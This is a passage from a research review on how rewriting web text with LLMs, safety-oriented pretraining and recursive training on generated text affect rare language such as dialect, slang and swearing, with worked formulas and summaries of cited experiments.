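| C4 web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.723 | 0.789 |
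| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 1.052 |

With 32% rewrites, the score improved by 5% on AAE tweets and by 12% on 4chan. Even the model trained only on rewrites did slightly better on both than the model trained on none. These results are evidence against the idea that rewritten text must make a model worse at informal language.

However, the result depends partly on the starting data. Educational pages contain little dialect, and almost all the lines in FineWeb-Edu are ordinary prose (84%) or list items (14%). A model trained on it has much to gain from other formats, such as FAQs and tables. The largest improvement was on code, which suggests that format explains part of the result.

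Rewrites helped less when the original text was better. Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with DCLM, a web corpus that gave lower average bits per byte even without rewrites. The best share of rewrites was only 10%, and the gain was smaller. For C4 and Wikipedia, the best share on their fitted curves was zero at all the computing budgets they measured in detail. A developer who starts with a broad mixture of forums and social media should not expect the improvements in the table.

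The style of the rewrites mattered less than whether the mix contained any. Roberts and colleagues trained small models on one FinePhrase style at a time and compared them with models trained on the other three. Using only FAQs was worse at every rewrite share they tested, by an average of 0.023 bits per byte. Using only tables was better at every share, but by just 0.004. They also tried removing one type of line at a time from all the rewrites. Every removal hurt prediction, and removing prose hurt most. These scores are averages over all 16 kinds of text, so they can't show which style is best for dialect or slang.

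An average can also hide a loss. Roberts and colleagues model the training text as a blend of two distributions, original and rewritten, with a share R of rewrites. Suppose a dialect form appears only in the originals. In the blend it has 1 − R of its former probability, so an ideal model needs

−log₂(1 − R)

extra bits each time the form occurs. That is 0.56 bits when R is 32% and 1 bit when R is 50%, and it grows without limit as R approaches 100%. A 100-byte tweet in AAE took nearly 14 fewer bits to encode with 32% rewrites than with none. It could contain a dialect form that had become harder to predict, and the half-bit penalty would disappear in the total.

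### Turning harmful pages into lessons

Most rewriting reduces coarse language as a side effect, but some developers set out to remove it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did so on the largest scale in *Safety Pretraining*, with more than 100 billion tokens of what they call recontextualised text.

They first scored each web page for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher score from two classifiers, one based on an LLM and one on a smaller model. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite potentially harmful pages using 12 prompts, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. They instructed it to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

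One example starts with a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The page has a blunt caption and leftover website text, such as an invitation to join the conversation. The rewrite is a dialogue in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. A model can learn more about the history from the rewrite. But the requirement that every sentence be safe in isolation would make it hard to quote a slur, even to explain what it means.

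An LLM changed pages with scores of 4 or 5 more drastically, turning each into a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses. It then turned these conversations into moral lessons in the style of an educational website. Little of the original wording is likely to survive in either format.

Maini and colleagues tested the approach on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken such refusals. Finally, they measured the attack success rate, or how often the models complied with harmful requests.

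| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All original pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewrites of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Deleting everything remotely harmful made the models slightly less safe, while rewriting made them safer. Maini and colleagues attribute the first result to the fact that a model never trained on harmful text has not learned how to respond to it. That fits the worry about future models, but the table measures only what a model will do on request. It doesn't measure whether the model can tell an abusive comment from a harmless one, since a model could be good at refusing while knowing very few insults.

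*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) uses much smaller models to compare deleting toxic sentences with rewriting them. A BabyLM is a model trained on 100 million words, about as much language as a child hears by the age of 13. Training one takes around 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard older model, so researchers can train a new one for each version of the corpus. A classifier labelled 3.12% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of BERT's corpus, even though much of the BabyLM text is for or about children. The BabyLM corpus also includes subtitles and transcribed speech, where casual language is common.

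Trhlik and colleagues test their models on stereotypes, grammar and world knowledge. Their comparison is therefore about how toxic text affects social bias, and it would not settle which of the two methods better preserves a model's ability to recognise abuse.

### Cleaning up 4chan

*Safety Pretraining* gives harmful pages a new form. A lighter approach is to change only the objectionable content. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) formally define the goal as finding, for each document x, a rewrite y that meets some requirement, such as containing no toxic content, while keeping the distance between x and y as small as possible. In practice, they prompted an LLM to produce the rewrites and did not calculate the distance for each one.

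Jiang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, applied the method to 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. After Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote the messages, their mean score from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch scored 0.14.

The rewritten messages kept much of the useful content. During the clean-up, the LLM also extracted facts from the messages and turned them into quiz questions. After fine-tuning on the cleaned text, a small Gemini model answered 92% of a sample of these questions correctly, more than before. Its answers also sounded more human, with Gemini Pro 1.5 failing to identify them as machine-written 31% of the time, compared with 4% before fine-tuning. But the same LLM cleaned the messages and chose the facts for the quiz, so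 the test favours information that the LLM was likely to preserve.

The team also concluded that the cleaned data was as diverse as the original. They measured the average overlap in two-word phrases between pairs of texts, where lower overlap means more variety. It was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the cleaned ones and 0.012 for the conversations written from scratch. A second measure of diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the texts, was slightly higher after cleaning.

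These results show that rewriting real messages produces a much more varied collection than asking an LLM to invent some. They do not show that rare forms survived. Suppose a two-word insult appears in 1% of messages, and each message contains 20 pairs of neighbouring words. Two messages picked at random will both contain the insult once in 10,000 times, and when they do, it adds 0.05 to their overlap score. Its contribution to the average is

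0.01² × 0.05 = 0.000005

If the LLM deleted every instance of the insult, an average of 0.0037 would stay at 0.0037. The tiny change would even count as an increase in diversity, because the messages would share one fewer phrase.

The average distance between random pairs of messages also barely changes when a rare form is lost. If 1% of the messages change, only about 2% of all pairs include one of them, and the distances between the other 98% stay the same.

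Counting specific words and phrases before and after rewriting would be a better test. Maini and colleagues did something close to this when they searched their data for phrases from 14 categories of harm. They found that rewriting greatly reduced the amount of harmful content, as intended. But neither the phrase counts nor Perspective's scores separate abuse from harmless uses, such as friendly insults, so they don't show how many harmless uses were also lost, which is the important question for recognition.

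### Adding a comment instead of rewriting

A developer can also mark harmful text without rewriting it. In a simple version of this, Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe passages, covering 5% of their length. Combined with the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons, this reduced the attack success rate to about 8%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) goes further by adding written comments to the text. The team used the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to score every document in 500 billion tokens of mostly web text. An LLM then wrote a short comment on each document with a harm score of 3 or more, and on an equal amount of harmless text. It followed a set of written principles and wrote in the first person, as an assistant reacting to what it had just read. The team inserted each comment at a random point in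 the document, after a token that marks the change of speaker.

Adding comments to harmful documents keeps the original wording, and the model learns to predict both. The harmful documents contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total, and the comments added 2.7 billion. A word that appeared 10 times per million tokens before the comments were added would still appear about 9.95 times. Rewriting the harmful documents instead could have removed the word from all of them.

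The comments also made the models safer. Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on the annotated text, on the same text without comments, and on a version without the harmful documents. The models trained with comments were the most resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Models trained with comments throughout pretraining also followed the written principles more closely than those trained with comments only at the end.

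So a developer does not have to erase harmful language from the training text, at least by these measures of safety. Training on insults together with judgements of them might also help a model recognise abuse, but this is a guess, because Minder and colleagues did not test toxicity identification. They tested the models' values, resistance to jailbreaks, general abilities and tendency to refuse harmless requests.

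## How rare forms are lost: the mathematics

The experiments so far follow text through a single round of editing or rewriting. If later models learn from that text, and their output becomes training text in turn, rare forms can disappear through drift or selection. Drift is the random loss of rare forms that a finite sample of text happens to miss. Selection is the systematic loss or gain that results when an editor, filter or sampling setting favours some forms over others. Riis (2026) models both in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, using equations that have exact solutions. In a web-sized corpus, drift is a minor threat to single words, but selection can make them rarer within a few rounds.

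### Drift

Riis starts with the simplest possible language model, which ignores context and draws each word at random according to its frequency in the corpus. In each round the model generates M new tokens, which replace a fraction α of the corpus. Suppose a form has a share μ of the corpus and turns up K times in the new text. Its next share is

next μ = (1 − α)μ + αK/M

K behaves like the number of heads in M tosses of a biased coin, so its average is Mμ. The expected next share is therefore (1 − α)μ + αμ, which is just μ. The variance of K is Mμ(1 − μ), so the variance of the next share is

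α²μ(1 − μ) / M

This variance builds up from round to round. The share wanders further from its starting point, although nothing pulls it up or down. The risk for a rare form is that it wanders to zero. If its frequency is p, the chance that it is absent from all M new tokens is

(1 − p)^M

For a word with a frequency of one in a million, this risk is about 0.37 when M is 1 million and about 0.00005 when M is 10 million. Ten times as much text makes it about 8,000 times smaller.

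A form is lost only if it is missing from both the new text and the old text that remains. For a word that occurs once in the corpus, Riis estimates the chance of loss in one round at roughly αe^(−α), where α is the fraction of the corpus that new text replaces. The chance is 37% with full replacement and 19% when a quarter of the corpus is replaced.

In this model, every word eventually either disappears or becomes the only word left, and replacing less text only delays this. Since a word's expected share never changes, its chance of becoming the only word left equals its starting share, so a word that starts at one in a million has a 99.9999% chance of disappearing.

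That can take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus. If the word occurs c times at the start and each round replaces everything, its chance of surviving n rounds is at least

1 − e^(−c/n)

A word with a frequency of one in a million would occur 5.9 million times in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. Even with full replacement, chance would typically change that count by about 2,400 per round, or 0.04%, and the word would almost certainly survive thousands of rounds. In a dialect with only 10 million words online, an equally frequent word would occur ten times. Its chance of surviving ten rounds would be at least 63% by the formula, and about 82% by a more exact version.

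Longer phrases are also more likely to disappear, because a phrase is rarer than the words in it. Riis ran the process on about 4 million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47% of the vocabulary remained, but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. When this model has no data on a two-word context, it uses a shorter one, which makes its prose more generic.

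When half the text was replaced in each round, 84% of the vocabulary and 68% of the sequences survived. The formulas suggest a larger loss, since replacing half the text should produce at least half as much random variation as replacing all of it. The program may have kept the same half every time, which would protect most words indefinitely.

### Low temperature and top-p sampling

Selection changes a form's expected share, and a larger corpus does not prevent this. The sampling settings used to generate text can cause selection. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens even rarer. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p.

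Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "The heater is" and considers four words, the last two of them informal:

| Next word | Original probability | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 60% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| faulty | 25% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| bust | 12% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| knackered | 3% | 1.0% | 0% |

The lower temperature cuts "knackered" to a third of its original probability. Top-p removes "knackered", because the other three words already add up to 97%, but slightly raises the probability of "bust".

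The effect of temperature compounds if each new model learns perfectly from the previous model's output and from nothing else. The original model would write "knackered" once for every 20 uses of "broken". That falls to once for every 72 uses after one round, about 450 after two, and about 6,200 after three.

Neither setting targets rare words as such. Top-p removes "knackered" here but might keep it after "I was up all night and I'm", where the model could assign it a higher probability. Still, rare words tend to be improbable. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that all the base models it tested (models without post-training) gave lower probabilities to grammatical sentences with rarer words.

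A shortage of rare words is easy to overlook. *GRAFT* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining random noise. A word's frequency fell with its rank r as 1/r^0.986 in human text from the same corpus, close to Zipf's law, and as 1/r^1.227 in the largest model's text. By those figures, the 10,000th-ranked word would be about nine times rarer in the model's text, relative to the most common word. The text's entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, still looked normal because common words dominate it.

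The problem largely disappeared in translation, where a model can copy rare words from the source. An LLM that edits a draft also has a source to copy from, so the sampling method may do less damage to edited text than to text written from scratch.

Developers can sample without cutting off the tail of unlikely words. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that top-p and similar methods did not improve accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, provided the model handled higher temperatures well. The choice of sampling method can matter over several generations of training. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025), one small model trained recursively kept its variety with plain sampling but lost most of it at a temperature of 0.9.

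### Repeated editing

Editing can reduce a form's share even if the model's sampling settings leave the tail alone. Suppose a share s of posts contains a form. In each round an LLM rewrites a fraction r of all posts, and a rewritten post keeps the form with probability q. Then

next s = s · [1 − r(1 − q)]

Suppose a rare form appears in 3.5% of posts, an LLM rewrites 35% of posts per round, and the rewrites keep one in ten instances of the form. One round multiplies the form's share by 1 − 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.685, which reduces it to about 2.4%.

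The form's share in later rounds depends on where each round's text comes from. If the LLM keeps rewriting the same corpus, the share after five rounds is 3.5% × 0.685⁵, or about 0.5%. If each round starts with new human posts, in which the form is as common as before, the share stays near 2.4%.

The first figure is close to the rate of swearing in Dawkins and colleagues' human tweets, and the second is close to the AI share of new websites in Dolezal and colleagues' survey, but they don't describe a real corpus. The assumed survival rate of one in ten is a little lower than the 15.6% rate for taboo sentences in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment. At 15.6%, the share after five rounds on the same corpus would be 0.6%.

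Drift changes the share far less than editing does. In a collection of a million posts, replacing 350,000 with a fair random sample would typically move the share by about 0.01 percentage points, while the editing in the example moves it by 1.1 points. A larger collection would reduce the drift but not the effect of editing.

The recycled case also assumes that every edit removes nine tenths of what is left, no matter how often an LLM has already rewritten the post. That may be too pessimistic. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had LLMs rephrase the same sentence 50 times in a row. When the models always chose the most likely token, they usually settled into a fixed wording or a short cycle. In one case, the wording alternated between "We start with a prologue" and "We begin with a prologue". With random sampling, the models kept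 producing new versions for longer. If a form that survived one edit always survived the next, the share after five rounds would be 0.7%, and it would never fall below 0.35%.

The web is somewhere between the two cases. People keep posting new text and seldom put the same post through an LLM five times. But if writers pick up an LLM's habits, as in Thejaswi and colleagues' model, even their unedited posts will contain the form less often, and the share will fall below 2.4%.

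Keeping old text doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a steady preference either. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove this for data that follow a bell curve in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. If every new sample comes from the model and only those closest to a fixed target enter the training set, variety shrinks towards zero even though all the earlier data remain. The loss is rapid at first and then slows.

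### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account of model collapse, includes drift as one of three sources of error. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model starts to lose information about the tails, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

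Statistical approximation error is their term for the error that comes from having a finite sample, and it vanishes as the sample becomes infinitely large. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will have the wrong shape, however much data there is. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the training algorithm, and can remain even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

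Shumailov and colleagues call statistical error the primary one of the three sources of error. At web scale, the other two may matter more for rare language, because adding data doesn't remove them. If a model underestimates how often people use a dialect form, it will generate the form too rarely, and the next model will start from that lower share. Algayres and colleagues found that small models learn rare words less well than frequent ones.

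Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe repeated training as a random walk. The sample size determines the length of each step, and bias gives the walk a direction. In their simplest example, each round estimates the average of a bell curve with a variance of 1 from n samples generated by the previous round. After t rounds the estimate has a variance of t/n, so the error keeps growing. If the sample size starts at n and doubles every round, the variance never exceeds 2/n. If the bias is substantial, the sample has to grow faster to prevent collapse.

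The three sources don't include the decoding method. For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which tracks several possible continuations (here five) and favours the most probable. The result therefore reflects both drift and a preference for likely wording, so we can't tell from it how much damage drift does alone.

### A cut tail and scaling laws

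A model's error usually falls as a power of the amount of training text, a relationship called a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) work out how this law changes when the training text has lost its tail of rare forms.

Their basic model is a pure memoriser. It answers a question correctly if the same item appeared in training, and otherwise fails. The items follow a version of Zipf's law in which the item of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^β, with β greater than 1. Training on T samples of real data gives an error of roughly

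T^(−(β − 1)/β)

If the training data come from an AI system that never produces anything beyond rank k, the error becomes roughly

T^(−(β − 1)/β) + k^(−(β − 1))

The second term is the share of real-world items that lie beyond the cut, and more samples from the same system can't reduce it. With β = 1.5 and a cut at rank 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, each term is 1% at a million samples. Going from a million samples to a billion would reduce the error from 1% to 0.1% on real data, but only from 2% to 1.1% on data with the tail cut off.

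That 1.1% is an average over everything people might ask. The model fails on every item beyond the cut, so it would be nearly useless to someone who asks mostly about those items.

A finite sample produces a similar cut by itself. An AI system that learned from T₀ samples of real data will have seen items only up to a rank of about T₀^(1/β). When every model learns from a sample of the same size, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations.

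Low temperature makes rare forms rarer without removing them, so the error keeps falling as data is added, but more slowly than with real data. In the same example, halving the error takes about 8 times as much real data, but about 20 times as much data generated at a temperature of 0.7. Dohmatob and colleagues state the condition for this result backwards. Their formula gives slower learning when frequencies fall more steeply with rank, as they do at temperatures below 1.

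Developers could add human text from the missing tail. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this restores the original scaling law only if the new text starts almost exactly at the cut. Text from deeper in the tail can still reduce the error, so their description of it as "worthless" is too strong. In the example, adding everything beyond rank 20,000 would leave a gap between ranks 10,000 and 20,000. The error would still level off, but about 70% lower, because most of the missing occurrences lie beyond rank 20,000.

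### What these models leave out

Riis uses simple word-counting models because every step has an exact solution, and doesn't claim that LLMs follow their equations. The simple models treat an unseen form as unknown, but an LLM can often work one out from familiar parts. An LLM that has learned the habitual "be" from other sentences can produce "she be texting" without having seen that phrase. The equations probably exaggerate the loss of such constructions.

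The drift formula may understate the loss of some rare forms. It treats every token as an independent draw, but rare forms come in clusters. If a word's 100 occurrences are in five forum threads, its survival depends on those five threads rather than on 100 separate draws. Dialect features also occur together, so one edit can remove several at once.

The equations also follow a fixed set of forms, but people invent slang and revive old words, which can replace some of what recursive training loses. However, new slang is rare at first, when drift and top-p sampling are most likely to remove it.

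Finally, a form can keep its share while its content changes. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models recursively on small pictures of clothing and accessories, adding noise to some of the generated images between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, the share of posts with a swear word might hold steady while affectionate insults disappeared, and a formula that tracks only that share would show no loss.

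## What language models lose in recursive-training experiments

When researchers repeatedly train small language models on generated text, the models' output becomes less varied in vocabulary and sentence structure within a few generations. The rarest forms don't always decline fastest, a result the simple equations don't predict. In one experiment, political posts became more neutral. No published experiment appears to have tracked a dialect or a list of swear words across generations.

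### Predicting real text

Shumailov and colleagues measured how well each generation of models still predicted human writing. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and had it write another, and so on. The team repeated the experiment five times and published sample outputs up to the ninth generation.

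When later generations saw no original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia articles rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the rise was minor. Before any fine-tuning, the model's perplexity was 115, so even the later models had learned a good deal about Wikipedia from generated text. (Elsewhere the paper gives 34, rather than 20, as the score after fine-tuning on real text.)

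Later models wrote more text that the first model would have rated as very likely, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The average does not show these opposite changes. Given an opening about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The added improbable text consisted of errors rather than rare human language. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

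### Vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They trained OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, for six generations on three tasks: summarising news, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from Reddit prompts. Each generation started from a fresh copy of OPT-350M and learned only from its predecessor's output.

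The table shows scores for human text, then for the first and sixth models. The vocabulary column gives the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. The other two columns give the average difference between pairs of texts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Vocabulary | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
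| Abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Variety in meaning barely changed, so a collection of texts can cover much the same range of subjects in narrower language. Guo and colleagues also conclude that story writing, the most creative task, lost variety fastest. Their scores support this only for sentence structure, where stories lost slightly more variety than news summaries. Between the first and sixth models, the vocabulary score fell by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts.

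The tasks are also hard to compare because the team used different sampling settings for each. For summaries, they set top-p to 0.1 and temperature to 0.3, which leaves a model very little choice of words. For stories, they raised top-p to 0.9 and temperature to 0.7, which allows more variety.

The decline in stories was much steeper when the team filtered each round's generated texts, discarding the 20% that a classifier rated least acceptable as English. A filter like this might also reject dialect grammar, though the team did not test that. Adding some fresh human text to each round slowed the decline only slightly.

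### Losses after one generation

In stories, most of the vocabulary loss occurred before any recursive training. The first model, trained only on human stories, already produced text with 37% less three-word variety than the human text. The sampling settings could explain part of this drop.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied this single step without the restrictive settings. They used OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families whose training text is public. They gave the models openings of three to five tokens from that text, had them add two to four more, and compared the results with the original continuations. Their score estimates the number of clearly different continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings.

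OLMo's training text scored 339, and its output with plain sampling scored 297, a loss of 12%. The score fell to 287 with top-p sampling and to 219 when the model always chose the most likely token. Pythia and GPT-Neo each lost about 8% with plain sampling. Since plain sampling doesn't favour likely words, the loss must come from what the models failed to learn. The loss persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Some of the missing variety may be typos and website clutter, which the score doesn't separate from useful language.

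The models lost less variety when they had more text to work from. In a test with longer passages, GPT-Neo's output scored about 17% below the training text after an 8-token opening and 6% below it after a 32-token one. An LLM that edits a draft has the entire draft as context, so it may lose less variety than one writing from a short prompt.

### Which grammatical forms decline

Overall scores can't show which forms disappear. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tracked 17 features of grammar, wording and punctuation in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and three Pythia models, which ranged from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them. Liu ran this for eleven generations, counting the original model, without adding human text.

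Before the experiment, Liu gave each feature a structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs in order to contain it. "However" has a depth of 0 because it can go into almost any sentence. A passive has a depth of 2, and a subjunctive, such as "if I were", has a depth of 3. These are some of the changes in GPT-2's output:

| Feature | Depth | Change by the last generation |
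|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers, such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Irregular past tense | 2 | −52% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Liu argues that a deep structure requires several correct choices in a row. If a model makes each choice correctly with probability p, it completes a structure of depth d with probability

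p^d

At p = 0.9, that is 90% at depth 1 and 73% at depth 3. When a model writes too few passives and then trains on its own text, the shortage grows.

Across the five models, a feature's rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its depth, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.23 with its original frequency. When Liu instead fine-tuned GPT-2 on new human text in each generation, the correlation with depth was 0.04, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the pattern.

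The evidence from any single model is weaker. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant (p = 0.14), though it was significant for each of the other four models. Liu also repeated the GPT-2 experiment three times over six generations and got correlations of 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 at the same point in the main run.

Deep structures did not disappear from every model either. Which ones declined, and by how much, varied from model to model. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, depth-0 features rose by an average of 345%, while depth-2 features fell by 3% and subjunctives rose by 4%. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44%, but passives fell by 50% and subjunctives by 44%.

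Some of the measurements are crude. Liu's software finds passives by matching word patterns and catches only about 31% of them. It counts words that end in "-ed" as regular past tense, including some that aren't verbs. The depth labels are also debatable, since "went" doesn't obviously need more grammar than "walked". But moving irregular verbs to a depth of 1 left the pooled result significant.

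Exclamation marks are an exception to the rule, since they have a structural depth of 0 but fell the most. Liu argues that they were too rare at the start, at 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, for the model to amplify them. But hedges rose, though they were hardly more common, at 1.16. Liu's explanation also relies on rarity, which structural depth was meant to replace as the main cause.

Chance can't explain the fall. The text would have contained roughly 800 exclamation marks at first, and random sampling would typically change that number by less than 4% per round. The choice of prompts is a more likely cause. All 32 prompts were openings of plain statements, and the output settled into an essay style, in which exclamation marks and questions are rare. Without those two features, the pooled correlation with depth rose slightly, to 0.57.

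The main limitation of Liu's comparison as evidence about rare language is that none of the features with a published frequency is rare. Even subjunctives appeared about 240 times per million tokens, while Algayres and colleagues set the threshold for rare words at ten per million. The comparison therefore shows that depth matters more than frequency among fairly common features, but it doesn't test what happens to a slang word that appears once per million tokens.

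The experiment shows that standard measures of variety can rise even as some grammatical constructions become less common. As questions and passives declined in GPT-2's output, the share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%, and the average depth of a sentence's grammatical tree rose by 45%. Longer sentences could explain part of the increase in depth.

### Opinions, swearing and dialect

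*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) provides the only direct evidence on stance. It tracked the political lean of generated tweets over 20 generations. Each generation started from a fresh copy of a model picked at random from a set of four, which ranged from 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The share of politically neutral tweets rose, while the share that were not about politics barely changed. The models therefore wrote about politics about as often as before but took fewer clear positions.

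The models had not gone through preference training, so the shift towards neutrality can happen without raters who reward balanced answers. But the political lean of the final generation depended on the lean of the original human tweets, and one model, Falcon3, showed a slightly stronger left-wing bias than the others. These results concern the overall balance of opinion, so they don't show whether any particular minority view disappeared.

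Liu found that hedging rose by 44% in GPT-2 and by 293% in Pythia-1.4B, which could make the text sound less committed. But counting "perhaps" and "maybe" doesn't show which opinions the text contains.

The closest experiment on profanity is in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 examples from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences used to study toxic text. In one published example, a human sentence about a lawsuit against a comedian quotes three insults. GPT-2's version of the same sentence describes an assault with a pen and contains no insults. This example predates any feedback between generations.

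The experiment was designed to track overall bias, not individual swear words. *Data Feedback Loops* mainly concludes that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. An LLM that softens most of the swearing in the text it paraphrases doesn't meet that condition.

The recursive-training experiments don't cover dialect at all. The nearest case is the French feminine plural "présidentes", which disappeared in the translation experiments that Vanmassenhove describes, but that is a standard word form. The usual measures of variety don't capture dialect either. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) explicitly excludes "socio-linguistic diversity". A model could stop using the habitual "be" with almost no effect on its scores for vocabulary, sentence structure or meaning.

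### Minority groups and rare categories

Shumailov and colleagues warn that improbable events often matter most to marginalised groups, but their Wikipedia experiment did not test this. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied minority groups directly in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, using image generators and classifiers. Each generator learned from its predecessor's images and each classifier from its predecessor's labels, so each generation learned the previous one's mistakes as if they were correct. In an experiment on face photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group vanished from the data.

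Complete disappearance is a much stronger result than any of the language experiments produced, but results for faces are a poor guide to how fast words disappear. Wyllie and colleagues also describe a feedback loop involving users. If a system works badly for a group, people in that group may stop using it, and later datasets then contain less from them. If dialect speakers left a website for this reason, the site would lose their future posts even if no LLM rewrote any text.

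*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found a related pattern in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Differences in how the models treated demographic groups grew even while perplexity improved, and grew most when the models trained on their own output. A developer who tracked only perplexity could miss this kind of harm.

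A developer might instead try to predict a loss before it happens, as Zhang and colleagues did for rare categories in images and simple two-dimensional data. They trained many models for one generation each, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and measured how much of the rare category each model reproduced. They then used these measurements and probability theory to estimate the outcome after six generations. They counted a category as failed if its most typical examples fell below half their original share.

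The forecasts were fairly accurate. In one test with pictures of clothing, each training set contained 72 real images and 56 generated ones. When the team added noise to the generated images, the method predicted a failure rate of 34.6%, and the observed rate was 35.4%. Without noise, the predicted rate was 10.9% and the observed rate was 8.9%. In the two-dimensional tests, the average error was below 6 percentage points for nine of ten types of model. It was 16 points for the tenth, which kept changing from round to round in a way that could not be seen from one generation.

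Nobody has applied the method to language, where it would be harder to use. The training sets had only 128 examples, and in the clothing test the rare category made up 20% of the original data. A slang word is thousands of times rarer than that, and a developer would have to decide in advance which of its uses to track.

### How the experiments differ from the web

All the language experiments are tiny compared with commercial training. Liu's models trained on 768,000 tokens per generation, while Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion, nearly 8 million times as many. By the drift formula, a word with a frequency of one in a million has a 46% chance of being absent from one generation of Liu's text, but almost no chance of being absent at Olmo 3's scale.

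The experiments also differ in their starting point, which could make them understate the loss. Shumailov, Guo, Liu and their colleagues all fine-tuned models that had already been trained on a large human corpus. Such a model may retain a rare word even if the latest generated text doesn't contain it. A model pretrained from scratch on depleted text would lack that earlier training.

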